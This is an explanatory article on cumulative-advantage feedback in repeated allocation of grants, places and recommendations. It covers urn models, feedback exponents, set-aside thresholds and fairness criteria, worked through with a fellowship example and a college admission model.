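# Rich-get-richer feedback in repeated resource allocation

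## How a past award can influence the next one

Governments, firms and charities hand out many resources in repeated rounds, such as research grants, college places, loans, police patrols and slots at the top of a ranked feed. Rich-get-richer feedback occurs when winning in one round raises the chance of winning in the next. Sociologists call this pattern the Matthew effect, or cumulative advantage. It can turn a small or accidental early lead into a large and lasting one. Much of the research is about which interventions prevent this, under what conditions, and with what drawbacks.

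Suppose a foundation awards 100 fellowships a year. In the first year, it receives 200 applications from the north of a country and 200 from the south, and awards 60 fellowships to the north and 40 to the south. The northern applicants may have been better that year, or the reviewers may have been tired by the time they reached the southern applications. From the second year on, the foundation divides the fellowships in proportion to what each region has won so far, so the north gets 60 every year regardless of who applies.

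The two regions are the groups in this example. A round is one cycle of allocating, observing results and updating the record, and here it lasts a year. The allocation rule is the procedure for deciding how much each group or person receives in each round. A group's share is the fraction it has received of everything allocated so far. The north's share is 60 percent after every round.

### Four channels

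The foundation deliberately wrote the feedback into its rule. Most allocators don't, but their decisions create feedback anyway. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers on automated decisions and sorts the loops into five types, according to which part of the process a decision changes. Four channels are enough to describe the feedback in repeated allocation.

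In the simplest case, the allocation rule itself counts past awards. Credit scoring is an everyday example. Repaying a loan raises the borrower's score, defaulting lowers it, and someone who never gets a loan cannot raise their score by repaying one. The award changes the record, even though the borrower's actual ability to repay may not have changed. This is not always harmful. Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommender system that initially underestimated one group's interest in an item by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and updating the record removed the error within 50,000 steps. Those updates contained accurate information about the users, whereas the foundation's tally of past fellowships contains no information about this year's applicants.

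The resource can also make its recipients better candidates. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (Pokharel, Sen and colleagues, 2025) uses college admission as its example. Each person in the model is a "high" or a "low" type, meaning more or less likely to succeed. Those who attend college have a high probability of being a high type afterwards, those who don't have a much lower one, and the next generation starts from there. The record is accurate in this case, and the people who got in really are stronger next time. Removing past awards from the application form would achieve little, because the recipients themselves have improved. The terms of an award can have a similar effect on results. A lender that charges a risky-looking borrower a higher interest rate makes default more likely, and then observes whether the borrower defaults.

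Feedback can also arise because the allocator learns only about those it serves, which is known as censored feedback. An employer learns how good its hires are but not how good the people it rejected would have been, and police record crime in the neighbourhoods they patrol. Pagan and colleagues simulated this with a model that began with no information and made the same prediction for every user, then added data only from users to whom the platform had recommended the item. Prediction errors quickly fell to nearly zero for the more interested group but stayed large for a long time for the other group. Those errors eventually shrank only because random noise occasionally pushed a member of that group over the threshold for a recommendation.

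Finally, people whom the allocator turns down may stop applying. Speech-recognition products have worked worse for non-native speakers, and if those speakers stop using them, companies collect training data only from native speakers and the products get even worse for non-native speakers. Pagan and colleagues simulated a version of this with 1,000 users, 504 of them in the less interested group. Anyone who received no recommendation left the platform, and a newcomer replaced them. After 10,000 steps, the less interested group had shrunk to 89 members, and it stayed at about that size. This result depends heavily on the assumption that a newcomer's chance of belonging to a group equals the group's current share of users.

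Withdrawal can also work against the allocator's own goals. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes a platform with 210 users and three creators, one of whom makes niche work that ten of the users love. A platform that maximises immediate engagement shows the niche creator only to those ten users, so that creator gets under 5 percent of total exposure. Creators in the example tend to quit when they get less than 10 percent. Once the niche creator leaves, the best relevance score available to the ten users drops from 0.9 to 0.2. Research funding provides some evidence on how often refused scientists give up in the same way.

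Each channel needs a different remedy. When the rule counts past awards, the allocator can change the formula. When the resource builds ability, a new formula helps only if it moves some of the resource to other candidates, or if someone provides the same benefit in another way. When feedback is censored, the allocator needs data from places it would otherwise skip, which means sometimes serving candidates who look worse on the available data. When candidates withdraw, the remedy is outreach or a guaranteed minimum, and it has to come early because no rule can select people who have left the pool.

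It is hard to identify how a past award influenced the next one, because a single decision can have several effects at once. A lending decision, for example, can change a borrower's finances, the borrower's credit score, the lender's data and who chooses to apply next year. If earlier refusals created a gap in ability between applicants, better data will not close it.

### What "escalating" means

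After ten rounds the foundation has awarded 1,000 fellowships, 600 to the north and 400 to the south. The gap has grown tenfold, from 20 to 200, but the north's share is still 60 percent. Whether inequality has grown depends on whether it is measured by the gap or by the share.

So it helps to keep three things apart. An absolute gap grows when the difference in units widens. A share grows when the leading group's fraction of the total rises. A gap merely persists when the leader's share stays above the other group's without rising any further. The strictly proportional rule gives a growing absolute gap and a persistent gap in shares, and no growth in the leader's share. Other rules, starting from the same 60 to 40 first round, behave differently:

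| Rule from the second round on | North after ten rounds | South after ten rounds | Absolute gap | North's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 510 | 490 | 20 | 51% |
| In proportion to past awards | 600 | 400 | 200 | 60% |
| In proportion to the square of past awards | 844 | 156 | 688 | 84% |

Under the squared rule, the second round divides 100 fellowships in the ratio 3,600 to 1,600, so the north gets 69 of them. This adds to the north's lead, which gives it a still larger share in the next round, and so on. The power to which a rule raises past holdings is called the feedback exponent, and urn models show its effect when chance decides each unit. Because the budget is the same every year, the north's growing share leaves fewer fellowships for the south, which gets 40 in the first round and 4 in the tenth.

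In *What Is the Matthew Effect?*, the sociologist Daniel Rigney argues for tracking the absolute gap. He imagines two bank deposits, one of $1,000 and one of $100, both earning 10 percent a year. After ten years the ratio is still 10 to 1, but the gap has grown from $900 to $2,335, which matters because it is the difference in what the two depositors can spend. He calls this a relative Matthew effect and reserves "absolute" for cases where the poorer party ends up with less than before. The argument is convincing for bank deposits but weaker for a fellowship that runs out after a year, where the split of the current round probably matters more than the total each person has received over time.

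Sometimes a group's lead and its share of new allocations both grow. *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems* (2022) reports a simulation of a service that suggests new contacts to members of a social network. With no fairness intervention, majority members' networks were on average 30 percent larger than minority members' at the start and 60 percent larger after 2,500 time steps. The majority's share of new connections also rose, so repeating a constant split does not fully explain the wider gap.

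### Three terms from the fairness literature

Suppose the foundation now stops using its tally and judges the applicants instead. It needs to know each group's qualification rate, the fraction of the group that would succeed with the resource. *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (Zhang et al., 2020) defines this rate as the probability that a member of the group is qualified at a given time. The definition specifies a time because a resource that builds ability will change the rate from round to round. Suppose 120 of the 200 northern applicants and 80 of the 200 southern applicants are qualified, so the rates are 60 and 40 percent.

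Demographic parity is the requirement that the allocator select groups at equal rates. Here that means 50 fellowships each, or 25 percent of the applicants from either region. Equality of opportunity is the requirement that it select *qualified* members of each group at equal rates. If the foundation picks only qualified people, that means 60 fellowships for the north and 40 for the south, half of the qualified applicants on each side. In symbols, with D = 1 for an award, Y = 1 for a qualified applicant and A for the group:

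- demographic parity: P(D = 1 | A = north) = P(D = 1 | A = south)
- equality of opportunity: P(D = 1 | A = north, Y = 1) = P(D = 1 | A = south, Y = 1)

The foundation cannot satisfy both demographic parity and equality of opportunity here without giving some fellowships to unqualified people. Under parity, a qualified northerner has a 42 percent chance of selection and a qualified southerner 63 percent. Under equality of opportunity, the overall selection rates are 30 percent for northerners and 20 percent for southerners. These rates would fail the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "four-fifths rule", which requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80 percent of the highest group's. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) describes demographic parity as a stronger version of that rule.

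Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed the second criterion because they thought the first, parity, was seriously flawed. An allocator can satisfy parity by choosing qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as it selects the same percentage of each. They expect this to happen where the allocator has little data on one of the groups. Parity also rules out a perfect predictor whenever qualification rates differ between groups, so it can reduce output considerably. The size of the loss depends on how many qualified applicants each group has. In the fellowship example, parity doesn't reduce output because the south has 80 qualified applicants for 50 places. If the south had only 30, 20 fellowships would go to people who fail.

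Repeated allocation creates problems for equality of opportunity. The criterion takes qualification rates as given, so if the south's 40 percent results from earlier refusals, it passes the old disadvantage on. It also requires the allocator to know who was qualified. Hardt and colleagues assume data on true outcomes, but under censored feedback the allocator doesn't see those outcomes for anyone it turned down. The 60 to 40 split that equality of opportunity produces here is also the split the foundation got by mechanically counting past awards, so nobody could tell from the list of winners which rule was used.

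### Where the idea comes from

The sociologist Robert K. Merton of Columbia University named the Matthew effect in 1968, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew: "For unto every one that hath shall be given." *The Matthew Effect in Science* drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates. The laureates repeatedly told her that famous scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little for comparable work, especially when they write a paper together or make the same discovery independently. Merton considered the laureates' account more credible because they were the ones who benefited.

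Merton's paper is mostly about credit, but a short section near the end covers money and people. Merton writes that centres with a record of excellence receive far larger resources, that their prestige attracts the most promising students, and that the rich get richer at a rate that leaves the poor relatively poorer, which in the terms above is a growing share. He reports that six universities produced 22 percent of the doctorates in the physical and biological sciences, and 69 percent of the PhDs who later won a Nobel prize. But these figures show concentration at one time, and good selection of students could produce the same numbers without any feedback.

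Merton qualified his argument twenty years later in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II*. He wrote that gaps widen until "countervailing processes" dampen them, and asked why Harvard, Columbia and Rockefeller together had only about a third of the American laureates and not nearly all. He cited a study that followed cohorts of chemists and biochemists over time, in which inequality in publications rose as a cohort aged but inequality in citation rates did not. He also repeated his 1973 admission that Zuckerman should have been a co-author of the original paper, which was itself an example of the effect it described, since Merton was the better known of the two and had received the credit.

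### Five views of the problem

Pokharel and colleagues argue that even when each round is fair on its own, lasting inequality can develop between initially identical groups once the group that is ahead gets even a slight extra advantage. Defenders of concentration answer that past winners do more with the next unit than anyone else would, so the gains justify the inequality. Others regard the loop as a data error, which arises when an allocator treats results from the places it served as if they described everyone. A fourth camp holds that equal treatment in each round solves the problem. Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2018) examined this claim for demographic parity in *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality* and found that it holds only under some conditions. Others, including De Pasquale and colleagues, hold that an allocator must maintain fairness across rounds, though it may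 fall short in one round and make up for it later.

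## When allocation by past share ends in equality, a lasting gap or monopoly

The foundation divided its fellowships exactly in proportion to past awards, so the north's share stayed at 60 percent. Most real allocation involves some chance. Reviewers score the same application differently on different days, and a lender deals with whichever borrowers happen to walk in. When chance decides who gets each unit, the same proportional rule can lead to very different splits between the two regions. The standard model of this process is an urn of coloured balls.

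### Pólya's urn

An urn holds six red balls for the north's past awards and four black balls for the south's. For each award, we draw a ball at random and return it with another of the same colour, repeating this indefinitely. A group's chance of winning each award therefore equals its current share of the balls. George Pólya devised the model to describe, among other things, the spread of infectious disease, as Pemantle recounts in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (2007).

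With probability 6/10, the first draw is red and the red share rises to 7/11, or 63.6 percent. Otherwise the draw is black and the red share falls to 6/11, or 54.5 percent. The probability-weighted average of the two shares is still 60 percent. The same calculation applies to every later draw, so the expected red share stays at 60 percent.

The actual share wanders by smaller and smaller amounts, because each new ball is a smaller part of the total, and settles at a level that differs from run to run. If the urn starts with a red balls and b black ones, the final red share follows a Beta distribution, whose density at x is proportional to x^(a−1) × (1−x)^(b−1). If it starts with one ball of each colour, every final share is equally likely. If the north starts with six balls and the south with four, the north's final share averages 60 percent, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points.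 The north has about a 9 percent chance of ending above 80 percent, and the south has about a 25 percent chance of ending ahead.

If the urn starts with 60 red and 40 black balls, the expected share is the same, but the standard deviation falls to 5 points and the south's chance of ending ahead falls to about 2 percent. The first draw moves the share by about half a point, compared with 4 or 5 points in the small urn. Chance therefore has most of its effect early, when the record is short. An allocator can reduce that effect by crediting each group with 50 notional awards before the first round. Under the proportional rule, this keeps the final share within about 10 points of one half in 95 percent of runs.

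The order of the draws does not affect their probability. Red then black has probability 6/10 × 4/11, which equals the 4/10 × 6/11 for black then red. Pemantle uses this property to show that the urn is statistically identical to a process with no feedback, in which someone picks a success rate once from the Beta distribution and every award is then an independent draw at that rate. An auditor with only one history of awards therefore has no statistical test that can distinguish a region that got lucky in the first few rounds from a region that had a 70 percent chance all along. The auditor would need several independent histories or information from outside the record.

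### Raising the record to a power

The squared rule in the fellowship example is the k = 2 case of a more general rule. If the north holds a units and the south holds b, the north wins the next unit with probability a^k / (a^k + b^k), where k is the feedback exponent. Past allocations have no effect when k = 0, and the rule is Pólya's when k = 1. If the north holds 60 units and the south holds 40, the north's chance of winning the next unit is 55 percent for k = 0.5, 69 percent for k = 2 and 77 percent for k = 3.

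The long-run behaviour changes abruptly at k = 1/2 and k = 1. The table follows a theorem that Oliveira and Spencer, in *Avoiding defeat in a balls-in-bins process with feedback*, assemble from earlier work.

| Feedback exponent | Shares in the long run | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Monopoly: one group receives every unit from some point on | The monopolist |
| Exactly 1 | A random split | One group, permanently from some point on |
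| Between 1/2 and 1 | Equal | One group, permanently from some point on |
| 1/2 or below | Equal | The lead changes hands forever |

In the third row, one group leads forever even though the shares become equal, because its lead in units keeps growing, but more slowly than the total. According to Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023), in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, the gap in shares shrinks in proportion to n^(k−1), where n is the total allocated, so the gap in units grows in proportion to n^k. With k = 0.75, by the time the total has grown 10,000-fold, the gap in shares has shrunk to a tenth and the gap in units is a thousand times larger. At lower exponents, the feedback is too weak to preserve a lead against random fluctuation, so the groups keep overtaking each other.

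The same theorem covers rules that are not powers, where a group's chance is proportional to some function f(n) of the number of units it holds. Monopoly is certain if the infinite sum 1/f(1) + 1/f(2) + 1/f(3) + … is finite, and impossible if the sum is infinite. The sum is about 1.64 for the squared rule (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) and grows without limit for the proportional rule (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …). The condition for a permanent leader is the same but uses the sum of 1/f(n)², so the boundary for power rules is an exponent of one half.

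Oliveira's *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* sets out the proof in a page. It replaces the urn with two alarm clocks, one for each group. When a group holds n units, its clock rings after a random, exponentially distributed wait with mean 1/f(n). The group then gains one unit, and its clock restarts with a mean wait of 1/f(n + 1).

Because the waits are exponential, if the north holds a units and the south b, the north's clock rings first with probability f(a) / (f(a) + f(b)), which is the urn's rule. A clock that has been running for a while also has the same distribution of remaining time as a fresh one, so when one clock rings, the other can keep running. The order in which the two independent clocks ring therefore has the same distribution as the urn's sequence of allocations.

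The average waits of a group that starts with n units add up to 1/f(n) + 1/f(n+1) + …, which is the average time it needs to collect infinitely many units. If this sum is finite, the group collects them all in finite time. Under the squared rule, a group starting from six units takes 0.18 time units on average and a group starting from four takes 0.28, so the leader usually finishes first, but not always. An exact tie has probability zero. If the north finishes first, the south holds a finite number of units at that moment. All later rings of the south's clock come after infinitely many of the north's, so they never happen in the urn. Oliveira calls them "ghost events". If the sum is infinite, neither group finishes in finite time, and both keep receiving units forever.

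Some rules are very close to the boundary, such as f(n) = n log n, which grows a little faster than proportionally. The sum of 1/f(n) is still infinite, so no group is ever shut out completely. But Gottfried and Grosskinsky show that under rules of this kind one group's share climbs towards 100 percent. If there are more than two groups, one of the others ends up with nearly everything that the winner leaves.

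### How early leads lock in

These results describe what happens eventually, but an allocator will also want to know how soon. Oliveira found that, for exponents above 1, a lead is very durable once the record is long. If the urn already contains many balls and one side has 52 percent of them, then with very high probability that side will never fall as low as 51 percent. Oliveira and Spencer found that the trailing side's chance of ever taking a permanent lead falls exponentially with the size of the starting record. Their result holds for any exponent above one half, so it covers the drop from 25 percent to 2 percent in the Pólya examples.

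Stronger feedback also makes narrow leads more likely to last. For exponents k above 1, Gottfried and Grosskinsky quote a formula for a near-even start, in which the groups hold N + g and N − g units. The leader's chance of becoming the monopolist is approximately the probability that a standard normal variable is below g / √(N / (4k − 2)). For a 55 to 45 start under the squared rule, that chance is about 96 percent. Under the proportional rule, the same leader has an 84 percent chance of ending ahead, but only with a larger share, not a monopoly. The formula is exact only in the limit of large N, but it is already close at this size.

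A short record can be misleading because a clear leader can take a very long time to emerge. Oliveira shows that the probability that the eventual loser still holds, say, 40 percent of the total after n units falls only as n^(1−k). Allocating ten times as many units cuts that probability by 90 percent when k = 2, but by only about 20 percent when k = 1.1. A mildly super-proportional rule can therefore look balanced for decades and still end in monopoly.

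The probability that the loser's final total exceeds n also falls as n^(1−k). When k is 2 or less, it falls so slowly that the average total over all possible runs is infinite, although the total in each run is finite. *Tails of explosive birth processes and applications to non-linear Pólya urns* (2024) extends this result to groups with different exponents. When the winner's feedback is much stronger than the loser's, the probability of a late monopoly follows the same power law as the probability of a large total for the loser, and strengthening the winner's feedback further does not change that power law's exponent.

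### A hundred fellowships a year

The foundation awards 100 fellowships each year, all at the odds implied by its record at the end of the previous year. The average path replaces each year's random result with its expected value to show the typical course. Under the squared rule, the north enters the third year with 129.2 fellowships and the south with 70.8. Squaring these totals to set the odds gives the north 76.9 of the next 100 fellowships, which brings its cumulative share to 68.7 percent.

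| North's share after | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Round 2 | 57.5% | 60.0% | 64.6% |
| Round 3 | 56.3% | 60.0% | 68.7% |
| Round 4 | 55.5% | 60.0% | 72.2% |
| Round 10 | 53.5% | 60.0% | 84.4% |

With k = 2, the south receives about 1 fellowship a year by the twentieth year, and its total stays below 200 however long the programme runs. With k = 0.5, the shares converge, but the north's lead in fellowships still grows from 20 to 71 over the ten years. Anyone who judges inequality by the gap in totals, as Rigney does, would say that even this rule makes it worse.

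*Time-dependent balls and bins model with positive feedback* (Sidorova, 2018) uses a different proof because the clock argument does not work when units arrive in batches. In its model, the budget, meaning the number of units per round, can vary, and each unit goes to a group independently at the current odds. For exponents above 1, one group's share still tends to 100 percent under mild conditions on the budget. Full monopoly fails only if the budget grows so fast that the logarithm of the total grows exponentially. A budget that is constant or rises by 5 percent a year leads to monopoly.

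Sidorova proves that at k = 1 neither group's share tends to zero, however the budget grows, but the result depends on each unit being allocated independently. She contrasts this with an older model in which each round's entire budget goes to one group, chosen with probability equal to its share. If the budget in that model rises by a fixed percentage each round, one group's share is certain to tend to 100 percent, even though the rule is strictly proportional. A funder that awards one large centre per round therefore runs a much greater risk of monopoly than one that splits the same money into a hundred separate decisions.

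### Urn functions and fixed points

Few allocators explicitly raise anything to a power. The urn function, which Bruce Hill, David Lane and William Sudderth introduced in 1980, is more general. It gives the probability π(x) that a group wins the next unit when its current share is x. If the urn holds n balls, the expected change in the share at the next draw is (π(x) − x) / (n + 1). The share therefore tends to rise where π(x) > x and fall where π(x) < x, in steps that shrink as n grows.

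The share can settle only at a fixed point, where π(x) = x. If π(x) is above x just to the left of the point and below x just to the right, small departures shrink and the point is stable. If the reverse holds, small departures grow and the point is unstable. Pemantle's proof that the share never settles at an unstable point has two steps. First, random draws keep moving the share a small distance off the point. Then, with some probability, the drift carries it away before further draws bring it back. *The trace-reinforced ants process does not find shortest paths* (Kious, Mailler and Schapira, 2021) gives a compact version that is easy to apply: for a smooth urn function, the share converges to a fixed point where the slope is at most 1.

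For the power rule, the fixed points are 0, 1/2 and 1, and the slope at 1/2 is k. When k is above 1, equality is unstable and the two extremes are stable, and the reverse holds when k is below 1. When k = 1, the function coincides with the diagonal, so every share is a fixed point and chance determines which one the process settles on.

The same analysis applies to rules without an exponent. Suppose each new customer asks three random earlier customers which of two products they bought, and follows the majority. The urn function is 3x² − 2x³, its slope at one half is 1.5, and one product takes the whole market. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (Franchini, 2025) reviews a version in which customers follow the majority with probability p and otherwise do the opposite. Equal shares are stable for p below 5/6. Above that, one product keeps a lasting lead without taking the whole market. At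 p = 0.9, the split is about 85 to 15.

An urn function that rises with x is not enough for lock-in. Franchini describes experiments in which van de Rijt gave one of two answers to a question a false head start of roughly 110 to 10. Popularity did make participants more likely to choose an answer. But when the less appealing answer had the head start, the urn function lay below the diagonal, so the feedback was too weak to preserve the false lead, and it wore away.

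### What a set-aside does

Suppose the foundation reserves a fraction e of each year's fellowships, splits that part equally between the regions, and allocates the rest by the old rule. The urn function becomes

π(x) = e/2 + (1 − e) × x^k / (x^k + (1 − x)^k).

Equal shares are still a fixed point, but the slope there drops from k to (1 − e)k. Equality is stable if this slope is below 1, so e must exceed 1 − 1/k. The threshold is 20 percent for k = 1.25, 33 percent for k = 1.5, 50 percent for k = 2 and 67 percent for k = 3. For other symmetric rules, the slope of the urn function at one half replaces k. The majority-of-three rule has a slope of 1.5, so it needs a set-aside of one third. This agrees with Franchini's 5/6, because going against the majority one time in six has the same effect on the odds as choosing at random one time in three.

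Below the threshold, the shares settle at an unequal split. For k = 2, if the leader's share is 1/2 + d, the squared rule gives the leader 1/2 + 2d / (1 + 4d²) of the competitive part. Setting the whole urn function equal to 1/2 + d and cancelling d gives 4d² = 1 − 2e, so the leader ends up with 1/2 + √(1 − 2e) / 2.

| Set-aside (k = 2) | Leader's final share | Other group's guaranteed part | Other group's winnings from the rest |
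|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 94.7% | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 88.7% | 10.0 | 1.3 |
| 30% | 81.6% | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| 40% | 72.4% | 20.0 | 7.6 |
| 50% | 50.0% | 25.0 | 25.0 |

The last two columns are fellowships per year out of 100. A 20 percent set-aside prevents monopoly, but the north's share still rises from 60 percent to about 89 percent. Of the south's 11 fellowships a year, 10 are the ones the foundation guaranteed. The set-aside barely improves the south's chances in the open competition until it gets close to the threshold, where it improves them greatly. A foundation that tried 10 percent, then 20, and saw the south win almost nothing in the competition might reasonably but wrongly conclude that larger set-asides don't work either.

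Franchini analyses a mathematically equivalent device in a model of wealth. Each new unit of income has a fixed salary part, divided equally between two people, and a capital part, which goes to one of them according to a power of their wealth. Salaries stabilise equality under the same condition. *Exact log-odds representation and mean-field criticality of a growing social group model* (2026) gives a threshold of the same form for the composition of a growing social group, and the two types still balance when the parameter is exactly at the threshold. The power rule also leads to equality at its threshold, though the pull towards equality is then extremely weak.

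With the proportional rule the threshold is zero, so any positive set-aside eventually restores equality, though this can take a very long time. In Franchini's formula for this case, the gap in shares shrinks in proportion to n^(−e). If the foundation starts from 60 to 40 and sets aside 20 percent, it takes 46 years to halve the gap in shares from 20 points to 10. It takes about 1,500 years with 10 percent set aside and five years with 50 percent. Meanwhile, the gap in total fellowships keeps growing.

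Pemantle discusses an extreme case, which Bernard Friedman devised in 1949. Each time someone draws a ball, they add 1,000 balls of its colour and one of the other. Many people find it counterintuitive that the urn still ends up half red and half black. The single ball of the other colour works like a set-aside of 0.2 percent. But the total number of balls must grow by a factor of about 2^500 to halve the gap, so in practice the urn behaves like Pólya's.

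These set-aside figures all come from a model that assumes the two groups are equally productive. If one group gained more from each unit, as in urns with unequal yields, the balance point would move away from one half. The model also assumes a single allocator. *The phase transition for domination in two interacting urns with power reinforcement* (2026) studies two urns that each follow their own record most of the time and the pooled record with probability p. When the exponent is above 1 and the pooling is weak enough, a single monopolist across both urns is not certain, contrary to an earlier conjecture that any pooling would guarantee one. Two funders that rarely consult each other's records may therefore leave room for both groups.

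The rule also has to stay constant. When k is above 1, a temporary set-aside gives only temporary equality, because an equal split becomes unstable again as soon as the foundation withdraws the set-aside. With k = 2, a small remaining gap in shares then doubles every time the total doubles. The long record built up during the set-aside slows this growth but doesn't prevent it.

Finally, old awards never lose weight in this model. Forgetting them can strengthen the feedback. Suppose the foundation counts only last year's fellowships and awards each new one by a random draw in proportion to them. Each region's expected share still stays the same from year to year. But because the record never gets longer, the random swings don't shrink over time, and eventually one region wins all 100 fellowships in the same year. The other region then has no record, so it can't win again. Starting from 60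 to 40, the north ends up with everything 60 percent of the time and the south 40 percent of the time, even though the same rule with a full record would give neither a monopoly.

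## The view that fair rounds can still produce lasting inequality

Every urn rule in the previous section depends on past awards. Pokharel and colleagues used their model of college admission to test a college that ignores past awards and judges current candidates without error. They found that a gap between two groups that began equally able is temporary only if being ahead brings a group no benefit outside the college.

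### The only rule that fits

The model has two groups of N people each. Everyone is either a high or a low type, and the college has places for a fraction α < 1/2 of the whole population. Pokharel and colleagues want the admission rule to be meritocratic, meaning that it admits no low type while a high type is still waiting. They also want it to be fair, meaning that it admits both groups at the same rate within each type. This condition is usually called equalized odds, and it extends equality of opportunity, which covers only high types, to low types as well. Finally, the rule must be efficient, which here means only that the college fills every place.

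They prove that exactly one deterministic rule meets all of these conditions. When there are more high types than places, merit rules out every low type, and fairness requires the same admission rate for all high types. Filling the college fixes that rate, so each group gets places in proportion to its number of high types. When there are more places than high types, all the high types get in and, by the same reasoning, the remaining places are divided in proportion to each group's number of low types.

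Anyone who attends college is a high type afterwards with probability p. A rejected high type stays high with a much lower probability q, and a rejected low type stays low.

Suppose the north and the south have 2,000 young people each and the college has 1,200 places, so α is 0.3. Let p be 0.9 and q be 0.4. The north starts with 1,400 high types and the south with 200, perhaps because of past discrimination. On the average path, the numbers develop as follows:

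| Generations elapsed | High types, north | High types, south | Places, north | Places, south |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,400 | 200 | 1,050 | 150 |
| 1 | 1,085 | 155 | 1,050 | 150 |
| 2 | 959 | 137 | 996 | 204 |
| 3 | 897 | 183 | 942 | 258 |
| 10 | 667 | 413 | 722 | 478 |
| 20 | 569 | 511 | 628 | 572 |

In the long run, both groups reach the same fraction of high types, α times p. This is 27 percent, or 540 people in each group. Pokharel and colleagues prove that the average path reaches this fixed point from any starting point, and the result also holds for groups of unequal size.

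### Why the gap closes, and why it takes so long

For the first two generations, the ratio of northern to southern high types stays at exactly 7 to 1. As long as high types outnumber places, the fair rule is strictly proportional and preserves the ratio, just as the foundation's tally did. The ratio starts to fall only when the college has places to spare, which happens because a tenth of its students don't become high types. A college with 1,200 places produces 1,080 high types on average, which leaves 120 places for low types, who are more numerous in the south.

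The gap therefore closes only because the college sometimes fails, so a more effective programme makes inequality last longer. Once there are spare places, each generation in the model multiplies the gap by (1 − α)p / (1 − αp). For p = 0.9 that is 0.86, so the gap halves in about five generations. Halving takes 12 generations for p = 0.96 and 48 for p = 0.99, and if p were 1 the gap would never close. In Pokharel and colleagues' simulations, raising p from 0.7 to 0.96 made the average time to near-parity almost seven times as long. The value of q hardly mattered, because it has no effect once every high type gets in.

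This result supports much of the view that gaps correct themselves. If the groups are identical and being ahead brings no benefit, the gap always corrects itself without intervention. But when p = 0.9 and a generation lasts 25 years, halving the gap takes well over a century.

Part of the delay comes from how the model defines merit. College raises a low type's chance of being a high type afterwards from 0 to 0.9, and a high type's chance only from 0.4 to 0.9. A college that wanted as many high types as possible would therefore admit low types first. In the example, doing so at equal rates in the first generation would nearly close the gap, with 830 high types in the north and 890 in the south. The total would be 1,720, compared with 1,240 under the meritocratic rule. Supporters of selective admission would object that strong students gain more from college than weak ones do. The model assumes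 the opposite, so it doesn't show how much a real college would lose, if anything, by correcting the gap quickly.

### Gaps that chance reopens

Parity holds only on average, because each student's outcome is partly luck. One group will sometimes produce more high types than the other, and the admission rule then carries part of that lead into the next generation. The lead fades and another appears, possibly in the other group. Pokharel and colleagues conclude that an allocator can't stop attending to parity once it has been reached.

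These swings are larger in smaller groups. With α = 0.3 and p = 0.9, the equations imply a typical gap of about half a percentage point for groups of 10,000 and about 5 points for groups of 100. The swings are also larger relative to the number of places when places are scarce. Pokharel and colleagues recorded the largest gap in each 100-generation run and compared it with the number of places. With places for a tenth of the population and about ten people per group, the largest gap was typically close to its maximum, meaning that at some point nearly every high type came from one group. With about 100 people per group, it was close to half the maximum. With places for half the population, it was less than a tenth of the maximum.

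Chance alone therefore matters little for university admissions, as Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest promotions within a firm and prestigious fellowships with few recipients as better examples. They also mention youth sport, where the oldest children in an age group get more coaching because they are bigger. That example fits less well because the older children start with a real advantage that is not due to luck.

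### A small bonus for the leading group

The second version of the model adds what Pokharel and colleagues call an affinity advantage. Whichever group currently has more high types gets a bonus ε, which applies only to members the college rejects. A rejected low type from that group becomes a high type with probability ε instead of 0, and a rejected high type stays high with probability q + ε instead of q. The college's rule doesn't change. The bonus represents the benefit that people who miss out on college still get from having successful friends, relatives and contacts.

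There is now a threshold above which the trailing group disappears from the college:

ε̃ = 2α(1 − p) / (1 − 2α)

Suppose the north already has all 1,200 places. Its students supply 1,080 high types for the next generation, 120 fewer than the college needs. If the north can find those 120 among the 800 members the college rejected, no places will be left for southern low types, and the south could regain places only through them. Finding 120 among 800 takes a bonus of 0.15, which is what the formula gives for α = 0.3 and p = 0.9.

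Below the threshold, the south keeps some places but never catches up. Solving the equations for the same α and p, with q set to 0 as in Pokharel and colleagues' theorem, gives these long-run averages:

| Bonus ε | High types in leading group | High types in trailing group | Leader's share of places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 27% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 30% | 25% | 54% |
| 0.03 | 35% | 20% | 62% |
| 0.05 | 41% | 16% | 70% |
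| 0.10 | 52% | 7% | 87% |
| 0.15 | 60% | 0% | 100% |

A bonus of 0.03 is much smaller than the 0.9 that college provides, yet it permanently gives the leading group 62 percent of the places. Scarcity makes exclusion easier. The threshold falls from 0.15 to 0.025 if the college has places for a tenth of the population, and rises to 0.4 if it has places for 40 percent. A more effective college also lowers the threshold, because it leaves fewer vacancies for the leading group to fill.

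Pokharel and colleagues checked whether this depends on having only two types of people by running a simulation in which ability varies continuously. Two groups of 500 start with the same average ability and a standard deviation of 1. The college admits the top scorers and raises their ability by 1 on average. Children inherit their parents' ability, including the college gain, plus some random variation. Rejected members of the group with more admissions get a random bonus in the next generation. The researchers ran the simulation 100 times for 500 generations and averaged the last 30 generations. Without a bonus, the groups split the places about evenly. With an average bonus of 0.06, the leading group had about 60 percent of the places, and with 0.24 or more it often had over 70 percent. Adding places reduced the imbalance but didn't remove it.

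Contrary to the simple model, the leader's advantage shrank slightly when the researchers increased the benefit of college, probably because the bonus was then small by comparison. Better programmes therefore may not always entrench a lead. The simulation also assumes that children inherit all of a parent's ability, which favours lasting gaps. Pokharel and colleagues expect the same pattern if abilities drift back towards the average, but they didn't simulate that case.

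### How realistic is the bonus?

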